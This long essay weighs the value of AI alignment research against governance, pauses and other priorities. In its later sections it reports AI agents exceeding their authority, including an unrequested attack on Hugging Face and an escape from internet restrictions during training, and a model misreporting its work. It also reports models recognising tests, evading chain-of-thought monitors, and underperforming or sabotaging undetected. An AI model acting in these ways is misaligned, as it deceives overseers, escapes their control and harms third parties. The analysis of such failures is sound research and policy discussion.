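Estimates of the risk from AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Other respondents estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI. Their median was 10%, even though this narrower outcome cannot be more likely.

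One critic of Carlsmith's report argued that multiplying a chain of probabilities can understate a danger, because catastrophe might happen even if one of the claims is false. Carlsmith doubted that such cases made up more than about half of the risk. In 2022 he raised his estimate of the risk to more than 10%.

We can learn little from most of these figures about the value of more alignment research. A forecaster might say 5% because they think alignment is easy, or because they think it is hard but expect thousands of people to work on it. Dalrymple's estimate is more informative because it assumes no further progress. If he is right, further alignment research could lower the risk of extinction by at most 5 to 8 percentage points. That is still a lot, and Transformer points out that a one-in-twenty chance of extinction could make AI the largest threat humanity faces.

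### Aligned with whom

Even complete technical success would not guarantee a good future, because the developers themselves might want to seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar discuss this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Loyal AI soldiers could help someone seize power as well as protect a regime from revolt. A head of state might deploy military systems that obey only him, or a company's leaders might build hidden loyalties into systems that the government later buys. A few people might also have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at hacking, weapons design or strategy.

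Alignment methods could make a coup easier, because a would-be dictator can't rely on machines that pursue goals of their own. Leike remarks that because simple interventions improve a model's behaviour so effectively, it would also be fairly easy to make an equally capable malicious version of Claude. But some alignment research works against coups. A method that finds hidden goals in a model can also find a hidden loyalty, if independent people get to use it.

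The possibility of a coup reduces the value of each percentage point added to the chance of successful alignment. Suppose that a future under broad human control is worth 100 units, rule by a small group is worth 20, and a future under misaligned AI is worth nothing. If successful alignment leads to broad control three times out of four and to rule by a small group otherwise, an aligned future is worth 80 units on average. The 1.5 points from the earlier example are then worth 1.2 units instead of 1.5. The reduction is larger if alignment research itself makes coups more likely.

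### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Each step can look sensible to those who take it, because a firm that keeps people in charge of every decision will lose business to one that doesn't.

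Christiano also worried that human influence might fade gradually, but mainly because people could not supervise so many machines. In Kulveit's version, people as a whole would lose influence even if every system did exactly what its operator asked.

Aligned AI systems could warn people about this and help them prevent it. Voters could tax machine labour, for instance, and live on the proceeds. But a warning doesn't remove the competition, and a country that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals. Aligned AI systems would also make an agreement between rivals easier to design and monitor, but whether governments would sign it is a political question outside the scope of alignment research.

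### The value of a future under unaligned AI

The examples so far assume that a future under misaligned AI is worth nothing. That fits Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, particularly if the machines have no conscious experiences, but it may not fit every system. Thorstad lists several reasons someone might deny that disempowerment is a catastrophe, including the possibility that humanity's successors would be wiser and more numerous than people.

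Hubinger compares what Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, would want if it knew more and thought much longer with what a typical human would want under the same conditions. He considers the choice between them close but would probably choose Claude. This is one researcher's impression of a model that already behaves well. There would be much less reason to trust a system that had deceived its developers to take power.

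In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), Christiano disagreed with people who would welcome whatever AI descendants chose to do. But he thought that some unaligned systems might be good successors, and that it was very important to find out which. If a future under unaligned AI were worth 30 units on the same scale instead of 0, and an aligned future 100, the gap would shrink from 100 units to 70 and alignment research would lose 30% of its value.

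### Near misses

The remaining worry is that a system with almost the right goals could do more harm than one with alien goals. Brian Tomasik, a writer who prioritises preventing suffering, has argued that an AI maximising paperclips would have little use for creatures that feel. A nearly aligned AI might create enormous numbers of conscious minds, because people value them, but get something wrong about how they should live.

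Small errors can reverse a goal. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI were training a language model on human preferences when a programming mistake flipped the sign of the reward. The model kept writing fluent English, but it learned to produce the text its human raters liked least. The researchers were asleep during the training and found the problem only after it had finished.

The value of alignment research depends partly on how often attempts at alignment end in a near miss, and how bad near misses are. Suppose that research prevents an alien outcome worth nothing, and that the result is equally likely to be a good future worth 100 units or a near miss. If a near miss is worth −50, the research improves the outcome by 25 units on average. If it is worth −200, the research makes the outcome worse by 50. Nobody has good evidence about how often near misses would happen or how bad they would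 be. People mainly concerned about suffering will tend to assume that near misses are worse, so they have more reason to favour research that detects errors before a system is in use over research that only brings its goals closer to human ones.

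## From high stakes to a presumption for safety research

A presumption is a default that holds until someone produces evidence against it. Courts presume that a defendant is innocent, which puts the burden of proof on the prosecution but doesn't show that the defendant did nothing wrong. Under a similar presumption in favour of safety research, people who want to improve the far future but know little about what works would put part of their effort into the research, and anyone who wanted that effort to go elsewhere would have to give a reason.

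This default is modest. It applies to the field as a whole, so it doesn't show that any particular project is worthwhile. It doesn't justify putting everything into research, since returns may fall as more people join. It also doesn't show that research is the best option, which would require Beckstead's comparative premise.

Philosophers distinguish two ways to defeat a default conclusion. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the conclusion is false, for example that safety research makes AI more dangerous, or that other work achieves more for the same effort. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the argument supports its conclusion, even if the conclusion is true. If people accepted the case for safety research mainly because their friends did, that would undercut it.

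High stakes do not help anyone choose between two ways of making the arrival of machine intelligence go well. Both ways have the same stakes, *G* − *B*, and roughly the same chance *q* that the difference lasts, so these cancel:

leverage of research / leverage of the alternative = (Δ*p*/Δ*w* from research) / (Δ*p*/Δ*w* from the alternative).

If the future held a thousand times as many people, both would be a thousand times as valuable, and their ratio would stay the same.

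### From an AI-dominated future to technical research

Magnus Vinding (2022) argues in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* that some altruists skip this comparison and move quickly from the premise that AI will dominate the future to the view that the best response is technical safety research aimed at scenarios of very rapid progress. Vinding points out that the premise leaves a lot open. The "AI" could be machine-learning software, digital copies of human brains, or people who gradually upgrade their own brains. It could hold most of the power in an elected government, or absolute power over everyone.

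The change could also take decades or centuries. Some people would still focus on rapid change because they think it has higher stakes. Vinding replies that values could also lock in under slow growth, and that altruists may be more likely to succeed, and less likely to do accidental harm, when events move slowly.

Even rapid AI progress might not leave one system in charge. An altruist might still focus on that scenario because influence over a single all-powerful system would matter so much, but this works only if the altruist picks in advance the system that ends up in charge. If many systems share power, institutions and social values may offer similar leverage, since they affect many agents at once.

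In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, a point-by-point reply to the Center on Long-Term Risk's essay, Vinding traces part of the problem to the word "intelligence". The essay defines it as the ability to achieve goals, but in Vinding's reading often uses it to mean only cognitive ability. Achieving goals also takes technology and culture. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more energy. Vinding therefore thinks that advice to focus on a future no longer run by biological humans is hardly different from advice to influence the long-term future, and that it doesn't single out the goals of a few AI systems.

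Part of this critique is out of date. Vinding doubted sudden change partly because of trends in hardware and economic growth, but AI companies now report that AI is speeding up their own research. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, judges that two American companies dominate frontier progress, which makes it easier to guess whose systems will matter. But the logical gap remains. Vinding thinks technical work is worth doing, and doubts that anyone would explicitly defend the quick step he describes. He wants altruists to compare technical work with alternatives such as improving institutions and diplomatic relations, building a movement, or saving money for later.

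### Law and governance

A training method does no good if the companies that build the most capable systems don't use it. Let *m* be the chance that researchers find a workable method in time, and *u* the chance that every developer who matters then uses it. If success requires both,

*p* = *m* × *u*.

In a hypothetical case where *m* is 60% and *u* is 20%, *p* is 12%. Raising *m* by one percentage point adds 0.2 points to *p*, while raising *u* by one point adds 0.6. Governance would be the better investment here unless raising *u* by a point took more than three times the resources needed to raise *m* by a point. If *m* were 20% and *u* 60%, research would have the same advantage.

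Some dangers would remain even if every system were aligned. Garfinkel gave instability as one reason to work on AI. Competition over AI could shift the balance of power between countries, give attackers an advantage over defenders, or make a government more likely to misjudge its rivals and start a war. Obedient systems on both sides would not prevent this. In 2018, Garfinkel thought these risks were plausible and barely studied, but he hesitated to recommend any specific policy.

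The usual reply is that governments are too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic likens political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He still wants legislation, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) he proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and would place independent evaluators inside each company. The law would also set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over the improvement of AI.

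The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of this but doubts it would bind a company that wanted to evade it, since such a company could easily game a risk report. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised evaluators employee-level access, but thezvi says they have not fully delivered it, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

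Better research would fix some of these weaknesses. Auditors need tests that companies can't game, and evaluators need ways to find out whether a model is hiding something. Research can also spread without a law requiring it. Amodei argues that other companies adopt safety methods once someone publishes them, and that they take an interest in Anthropic's practices when job candidates say they turned them down because of those practices. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead accelerates the whole field.

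### Slowing down

MIRI spent years on technical alignment before it decided that the work was unlikely to succeed in time. In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI (2024) explained why policy and communications would now probably take priority over research. GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and politicians and the public had turned out to be more willing to discuss human extinction. MIRI's new objective was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It thought this very unlikely to work, but more likely than any other plan it knew of. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI researchers, finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in every course it considers except the one in which governments build an "off switch" and use it.

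Some people close to MIRI disagreed. Lisa Thiergart, a colleague, argued in a footnote to the announcement that MIRI's advantage still lay in research, especially on what regulators should measure. She also expected more from influencing AI companies than from legislation over the next one to three years. A commenter estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment. If those few attempts were similar, their failure may show only that everyone began with the wrong concepts, as physicists did when they spent decades looking for the ether before special relativity made it unnecessary. Another participant defended MIRI's pessimism, but admitted that without it they would be much less keen on government intervention. The choice between research and a halt therefore depends heavily on how hard alignment is.

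Amodei (2026) reaches a milder conclusion from a more hopeful view of research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he says calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of the time were too weak to deceive people or pursue plans coherently, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much more informative. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger if developers used it to advance alignment.

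He changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate AI research and because, in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Many people in the industry already shared his concern. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that employees of the leading companies signed a statement that month asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case the world needs one.

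The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes detailed scenarios, wants a much longer delay. In its *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that a few months would be too short. He says misaligned systems might hide their goals, so developers can't count on noticing each failure and fixing it. Developers may also have to stop several times and restart training with a different design.

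Kokotajlo doubts that even a decade would be enough if only humans did the research. He hopes developers would use the time to build trustworthy AI researchers of roughly human ability, then set vast numbers of them to work on alignment. Under the same agreement, companies would publish their training methods and alignment techniques so that outside researchers could build on them and spot dangerous practices.

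A decade in which nobody studied alignment would give governments and the public longer to prepare, but developers would still not know how to make a superintelligence safe. Research and delay make each other more valuable, because delay gives researchers more time to finish their work. Soares and Yudkowsky instead think people should use the time to enhance human intelligence first, and leave alignment to those smarter successors.

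A slowdown may never happen. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back China. The United States has since taken steps towards an incident hotline with China, which is much less than a joint limit on progress. *AI 2040* gives its plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does.

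If a deal collapsed, it could make matters worse, because the world would have accumulated more computing power and any new race would go faster. The plan therefore includes ways to destroy the data centres that countries build after signing. Amodei opposes a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that his company is preparing to sell shares to the public, and he says that the leading developers would keep their commercial advantage under coordinated pacing. That is a reason to examine his version of the proposal carefully, but his point about using the time doesn't depend on his motives.

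### Improving the futures that survive

Research, laws and slowdowns are all attempts to raise *p*. Another approach is to raise *G*, the value of the future if machine intelligence arrives safely.

In 2018 Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, argued that AI alignment should be a lower priority than moral circle expansion, which means persuading people to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings. Anthis reasoned that if AI does what its owners want, the result depends on whom they care about. A large future could contain enormous numbers of animals and digital minds that can suffer, and people have often treated defenseless beings very badly. Anthis also thought moral circle expansion was more neglected than alignment, because nearly everyone has a selfish reason to prevent an AI disaster, while few people speak for the powerless.

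The main difficulty with trying to improve human values is that the changes may not last. Tarsney expected changes in values to be easier to undo than the prevention of extinction, and if alignment fails, the AI's goals replace human values, however generous those have become. Moral change can also take generations. The case for pursuing it is stronger if lock-in comes soon and preserves the attitudes of the time, or if advocates can persuade the few companies that choose what values to train into their models.

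*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) gives a more general version of the argument. It defines *S* as the chance that we avoid a near-total loss of value this century. *F* is the expected value of the future if we do avoid it, as a share of the best that humanity could feasibly achieve. The expected value of the future is then *S* × *F*. Certain survival would add (1 − *S*) × *F*, and making every surviving future as good as possible would add *S* × (1 − *F*). MacAskill thinks *S* is above 80% and *F* below 10%. The table shows three of his illustrations and, in the last row, an invented case in which surviving futures are nearly ideal.

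| *S* | *F* | Gain from certain survival | Gain from ideal futures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |
| 80% | 90% | 18% | 8% | 0.44 |

Nobody can solve either problem completely, so it is better to compare small improvements. With the first row's figures, an extra percentage point of *F* is worth eight times as much as a point of *S*. Research aimed at survival is still the better choice if the same effort would raise *S* by more than eight times as many points as it would raise *F*. MacAskill considers tractability the best objection to his view. He claims only that the two kinds of work are of similar priority, and is not confident that improving surviving futures comes first.

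His low figure for *F* also depends on a demanding standard. He and Fin Moorhouse define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and argue that a world most people would call wonderful could still fall far short of it. Someone who thinks a free and prosperous society already achieves most of what matters will set *F* much higher, and so will have a stronger reason to work on survival. In support of his own view, MacAskill adds that a world that narrowly escapes catastrophe is probably worse coordinated than one that was never in danger, so the futures that safety work saves may be worse than average.

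In practice the two aims overlap. MacAskill suggests, among other things, giving advanced AI good, reflective values, so that it does more than accept human correction. Alignment researchers would do much of that work. Preventing a dictatorship and setting rules for space or the rights of digital beings are mostly political tasks, but they matter more if people survive to benefit from them. Because the model multiplies *S* by *F*, progress on either makes progress on the other more valuable.

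### Tiny chances of enormous value

Tarsney's grant came out ahead of the health programme mainly because of scenarios with a combined probability of one in a million. Many people feel that something has gone wrong when such unlikely scenarios decide a choice. Philosophers use the word fanaticism for the view that any chance of a good enough outcome, however tiny, is better than a certain benefit, however large. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow and create a trillion happy lives. If you think he has a one in a billion chance of keeping his word, the offer is worth a thousand lives in expectation, and he can promise more if you still refuse.

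One response is to ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. But suppose ten million people could each lower the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million. Under this rule, each would ignore their own contribution, although together they would lower the risk by ten percentage points.

Thresholds also have a problem with gradual trade-offs. Suppose someone can save a million lives for certain, and can swap this for a 90% chance of saving a thousand times as many. That seems a good trade, and so does another swap on the same terms. But after 200 swaps, the chance of saving anyone is less than one in a billion. To avoid such a tiny chance, the person has to refuse a swap at some point, giving up a thousandfold gain to keep a slightly better chance of saving anyone.

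Another response is that each additional life adds less value than the last, and total value has a limit. This takes away the mugger's advantage, but it also reduces the value of the vast populations that make the far future seem so important.

The case for safety research mostly does not depend on fanaticism. Carlsmith estimated the danger at about 5% and Amodei at 25%. Neither figure is tiny, though one person's share in reducing the danger is. If 10,000 researchers together lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point, the average share would be one in a million. People act on smaller chances than that when they fasten a seat belt for a short drive. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of extinction is worth about 8,000 lives in expectation, even if future generations count for nothing. Someone who rejects fanaticism can therefore still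 support the research, though for reasons that have little to do with the far future.

The objection has more force against anyone who thinks the research is almost certain to fail but supports it because 10<sup>24</sup> lives are at stake. This reasoning doesn't support safety research in particular, since an iodine programme or a peace treaty also has some tiny chance of affecting the same lives.

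How well anyone can establish that the chance is not negligible also matters. Garfinkel thought that work on nuclear war and pandemics had a firmer minimum value than work on AI. Nuclear war has almost happened before, and he thought it would be hard to be more than 99% sure that humanity would recover from one. In 2018 he saw no comparable minimum for AI. The attack on Hugging Face provides part of one, because capable systems did harm that nobody had requested, but the economic damage was minimal and the loss of control was temporary. MacAskill also worries that abstract arguments can lead people astray, and says he would not abandon common sense because of his own.

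### Reasons that change while the conclusion stays

Garfinkel also asked whether effective altruists are drawn to AI for social reasons. It is more fun to talk about than most causes, and it is a surprising, contrarian answer to what matters most. By 2018 interest in AI had become part of the movement's culture, although most members did not rank it first and it received only about 5% of Open Philanthropy's grants.

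Criticism or visible failure would normally correct a bias like this, but Garfinkel expected little of either. Sceptical AI researchers seldom read the arguments closely enough to answer them in detail, other doubters worry about sounding ignorant, and nobody can observe the far future to check whether the work succeeded.

He proposed watching for what he called justification drift, in which a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons change. He had noticed this in himself, having first come to the subject out of concern about accidents with very powerful systems and later given more weight to war and instability. He also knew technical researchers who had once worried about a sudden jump in a single system's abilities. They were still quite concerned, but their arguments no longer depended on such a jump.

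Vinding suspects a related bias. People who keep discussing the same AI scenarios may come to find them more likely because they are familiar. A harsher critique, Public Seminar (2026), claims that longtermism grew out of conversations among AI researchers, and that longtermist philosophers help AI companies distract attention from the harm those companies do. A view's origins can't show that it is false, but if longtermists and AI developers formed their opinions together, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

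A change of reasons can also be an honest response to evidence. Two signs of this are that people became less confident when the old reason failed, and that the new reason existed before they needed it. The argument for AI work does fairly well on timing. Christiano described a gradual loss of human influence in 2014, the same year Bostrom popularised the sudden takeover, so nobody invented the gradual version later to rescue the conclusion. Garfinkel's researchers are less reassuring on confidence, because they gave up an important premise and remained worried.

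MIRI's history is harder to judge. By its own account, it originally aimed to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because its founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. It turned to alignment around 2003 and now campaigns for a halt. It reversed its position on building AI and gave up a research programme that its leaders thought had failed, which suggests that it can change its plans in response to evidence. But it has always considered AI decisive for the future, and Garfinkel's test applies to that belief too.

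## What the record shows about research changing AI systems

The presumption in favour of safety research would not survive good evidence that the research never changes AI systems. For a technical result to improve the far future, several things have to happen in order:

1. Researchers make a finding.
2. Someone turns the finding into a method that works on large models.
3. A leading developer adopts the method.
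4. The systems that people use behave differently because of it.
5. The long-run outcome changes.

Each step can fail even when the earlier ones succeed. If each of the four steps after the finding has a 50% chance of succeeding once the previous step has succeeded, one finding in sixteen affects the long run.

Papers and company documents give fairly good evidence about whether a finding became a method and whether a developer adopted it. The evidence about whether the method changed models' behaviour is weaker, because most measurements come from developers testing their own models. There can be no evidence yet about the long-run outcome. A method might improve every chatbot in use today and still fail on systems too capable for people to supervise, as Hubinger fears.

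Research can also work by informing a decision, such as whether to release a model, instead of supplying a method.

### Learning from human feedback

The method that has gone furthest along this chain began with a problem in reinforcement learning, which is that programmers can write down a reward for an Atari game but not for most of the things people want. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had people watch pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour and pick the better one. A second model learned to predict these choices, and its predictions became the system's reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make.

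In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that often continued a user's text instead of doing what the user asked. People ranked several answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained the model to produce answers people would rank highly. Raters preferred the answers of a version trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, which came out that November, used nearly the same method, and other leading developers adopted versions of it.

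Alignment research changed systems in very wide use about five years after the original paper. This is evidence against the old worry that early technical work would be irrelevant by the time it mattered. It is weaker evidence about whether advanced AI will be safe, because the method trains models to do whatever raters approve of. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made it flatter users excessively, and partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The method may also have sped up AI development as a whole, because it made language models much easier to sell.

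### Written principles

Human ratings are slow to collect, and they leave the raters' standards unstated. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wrote the standards down as a short list of principles. Their model answered a request designed to draw out something harmful, criticised its answer using one of the principles, and rewrote it. The researchers trained the model on the rewritten answers. They then had a model compare pairs of answers and pick the one that better fitted a principle. These choices replaced human ratings of harmfulness, but people still rated helpfulness.

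Anthropic used Constitutional AI to train Claude and published the principles in 2023. It adopted the method quickly because the same company did the research and sold the product. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution, with a larger share of the text explaining the reasons for the intended behaviour. OpenAI began publishing its own specification of how its models should behave in 2024.

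A public text lets outsiders compare what a company intended with what its model does. It is harder to tell how much of a model's behaviour comes from the text, because each new model also differs from the last in size, data and the rest of its training. Leike's experience with simple changes to training data suggests that ordinary parts of training can matter a lot.

If the values of AI systems could one day persist for a very long time, the content of these documents may matter as much as the technique used to instill it, because a method that reliably gives a model the values in a text will also give it the text's mistakes.

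### Audits and interpretability

Auditors look for problems that a model's ordinary good behaviour might conceal. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether audits could work by training a model to pursue a hidden objective and asking four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, using interpretability, searches of the training data and tests of the model's behaviour. The team that failed could only talk to the model and had no access to its internal workings or training data.

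Later that year, audits of this kind became part of decisions about real products. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used interpretability to examine why the model behaved well in tests. The system card, Anthropic's report on the model's test results, describes internal patterns that responded to artificial or suspicious situations. When researchers suppressed some of these patterns, the model misbehaved more often. Its good behaviour in tests therefore seems to have depended partly on detecting that the situations were staged.

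OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) groups the company's methods under three headings: fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing. Fixed tests can show whether a known fault has become rarer. Monitoring covers what models do in real work, and adversarial audits look for faults that no test covers yet. OpenAI treats models' awareness of being tested as a limit on what fixed tests can show.

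Interpretability and auditing have gone from research to routine use at leading developers within a couple of years. They have revealed real problems, including one that weakens many of the other measurements. But it is easier to judge whether an audit has found a hidden objective that colleagues planted than to confirm that a commercial model has none.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Since 2024, two research groups, led by Joshua Clymer and Marie Buhl, have proposed using them for frontier AI. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, referring to this work. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that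 tests advanced models, made safety cases a research topic.

OpenAI's safety-case process now calls for stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on a policy statement the company published in November 2026. OpenAI accepts that this will slow releases.

Developers can adopt a research idea in a weaker form. Feakins and colleagues complain that most safety cases for AI start from a finished model and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers test engines by firing birds at them, but they also rely on decisions they made throughout the design to reduce the chance of an accident. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a document that merely confirms a decision already made. OpenAI's move into training answers part of this complaint, provided that a bad result can change how training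 proceeds.

### The model OpenAI did not release

The clearest case of alignment tests changing a commercial decision came in September 2026, when OpenAI scrapped its planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was better than earlier ones at finishing hard tasks without help, but worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest about what it had and had not done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

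Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (LBC, *OpenAI scraps rollout of latest model amid safety concerns*). She described a trade-off between training a model to persist when a task becomes difficult and keeping it within its instructions.

OpenAI called off a launch planned for the following weeks and announced this the day before its annual developer conference. A company that ran alignment tests only for show would have had little reason to do so. Still, OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard for passing and described the result itself. It also acted after a summer of damaging incidents, when the leaders of several AI companies were already calling for a slower pace. The tests gave it a reason to stop, but in a calmer year the same results might have led to a different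 decision.

OpenAI's later release of GPT-6.2 Astra also limits the significance of the case. In the system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says the model did about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Poor reporting had helped to stop GPT-6.1, but the fault, though possibly milder in GPT-6.2, did not stop that release. thezvi adds that tests become more misleading as models improve, so a similar score may mean that developers are losing ground.

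### Better scores and harder monitoring

OpenAI's reports on GPT-6 Astra contain both good and bad news about alignment. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reports improvements throughout training, from selecting data to grading answers in reinforcement learning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found Astra less likely to carry out unauthorised transactions, lose data or get round controls in realistic office work.

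A change in deployed systems should produce this kind of evidence, and the fault is unlikely to have halved over so many tasks by chance. But the evidence comes from a company reporting on its own product, and the two models differ in too many ways to tell how much of the improvement came from alignment research.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports a contrasting result from an outside test, in which the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out simulated attacks on software suppliers without authorisation. Both results can be true, because a model may behave better in everyday coding and worse in a security exercise, and a more capable model will complete more of the attacks it starts. Still, OpenAI's figure alone would have given too favourable a picture.

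OpenAI's own overview also contains bad news about the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Monitors, usually other AI systems, read this text for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI found that Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected.

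These results come mainly from experiments in which people told the model to evade monitoring, so they are better evidence of what it can do than of what it tends to do. OpenAI also saw no sign of secret codes in its reasoning. But GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Reading a model's reasoning is one of the simplest ways to catch a misaligned system, and it is becoming less dependable as capabilities grow. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment that do not rely on the chain of thought.

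### Agents that exceeded their authority

The July attack on Hugging Face is the most prominent evidence that methods already in use were not enough. The AI agents that carried it out were completing a cybersecurity test. Fortune (2026) reports that they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, which OpenAI has since deactivated. Anthropic found that Claude had done something similar, according to MacRumors (2026), and the Australian government and the United Nations later discovered that OpenAI's agents had used comparable but less extensive techniques on their websites.

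In September another OpenAI agent got past the restrictions on its internet access during training and contacted a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes. OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

The incidents show that developers with some of the largest alignment teams in the world could not reliably stop their own systems from exceeding their authority. But alignment research may still have had an effect, because nobody can observe how the same agents would have behaved without it. A company that builds more capable agents every few months could also see more incidents even if each new model were better aligned than the last.

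OpenAI says that, judging from tests it ran afterwards, the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the July attack. If so, the company already had usable methods but had not applied them to its internal experiments, and a new discovery would not have fixed that failure. Many of the models in the known incidents were never meant for release, so a decision like the one on GPT-6.1 Astra would not have prevented those incidents either.

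OpenAI responded by training GPT-6 Astra to respect safety restrictions more reliably. It also cut its training environments for frontier models off from the live internet and built a control system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Containment is limited because staff who use a model in their daily work give it access to the internet, internal messages and the company's code. According to IT之家, OpenAI's policy is then to rely more heavily on the model's alignment, along with monitoring and other safeguards.

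### Commitments that companies can withdraw

By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks describing how they would manage severe risks, though a developer can later drop a safety practice it has adopted. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

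The companies' plans for preventing loss of control, which bear directly on alignment research, were among the weakest parts of the frameworks and typically described open research questions instead of measures the companies would take. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development. Some revisions had weakened earlier commitments without clear justification.

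The scores measure documents, so a company could behave better or worse than its framework. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which helped develop the standard they applied. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But their concern about weakening soon looked justified, because in 2026 the highest-scoring company, Anthropic, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

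Research on dangerous capabilities had helped to make such pledges possible by giving companies something to measure, but it could not make a company keep them when its rivals were moving ahead. Bengio and colleagues found early in 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements. California, for example, can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. Practices that last only while they are convenient have low persistence, which weakens the case that the research behind them will shape the far future, however good that research is.

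### What researchers publish

Few published papers study real AI systems, so they offer limited evidence on whether research changes those systems. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) classified 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Of the 2,182 safety papers over the whole period, only 0.8%, or about 17, draw on evidence from deployed systems. The table compares safety papers with papers on AI ethics, which covers harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. A paper can count in more than one row.

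| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Internal workings of models | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies with people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
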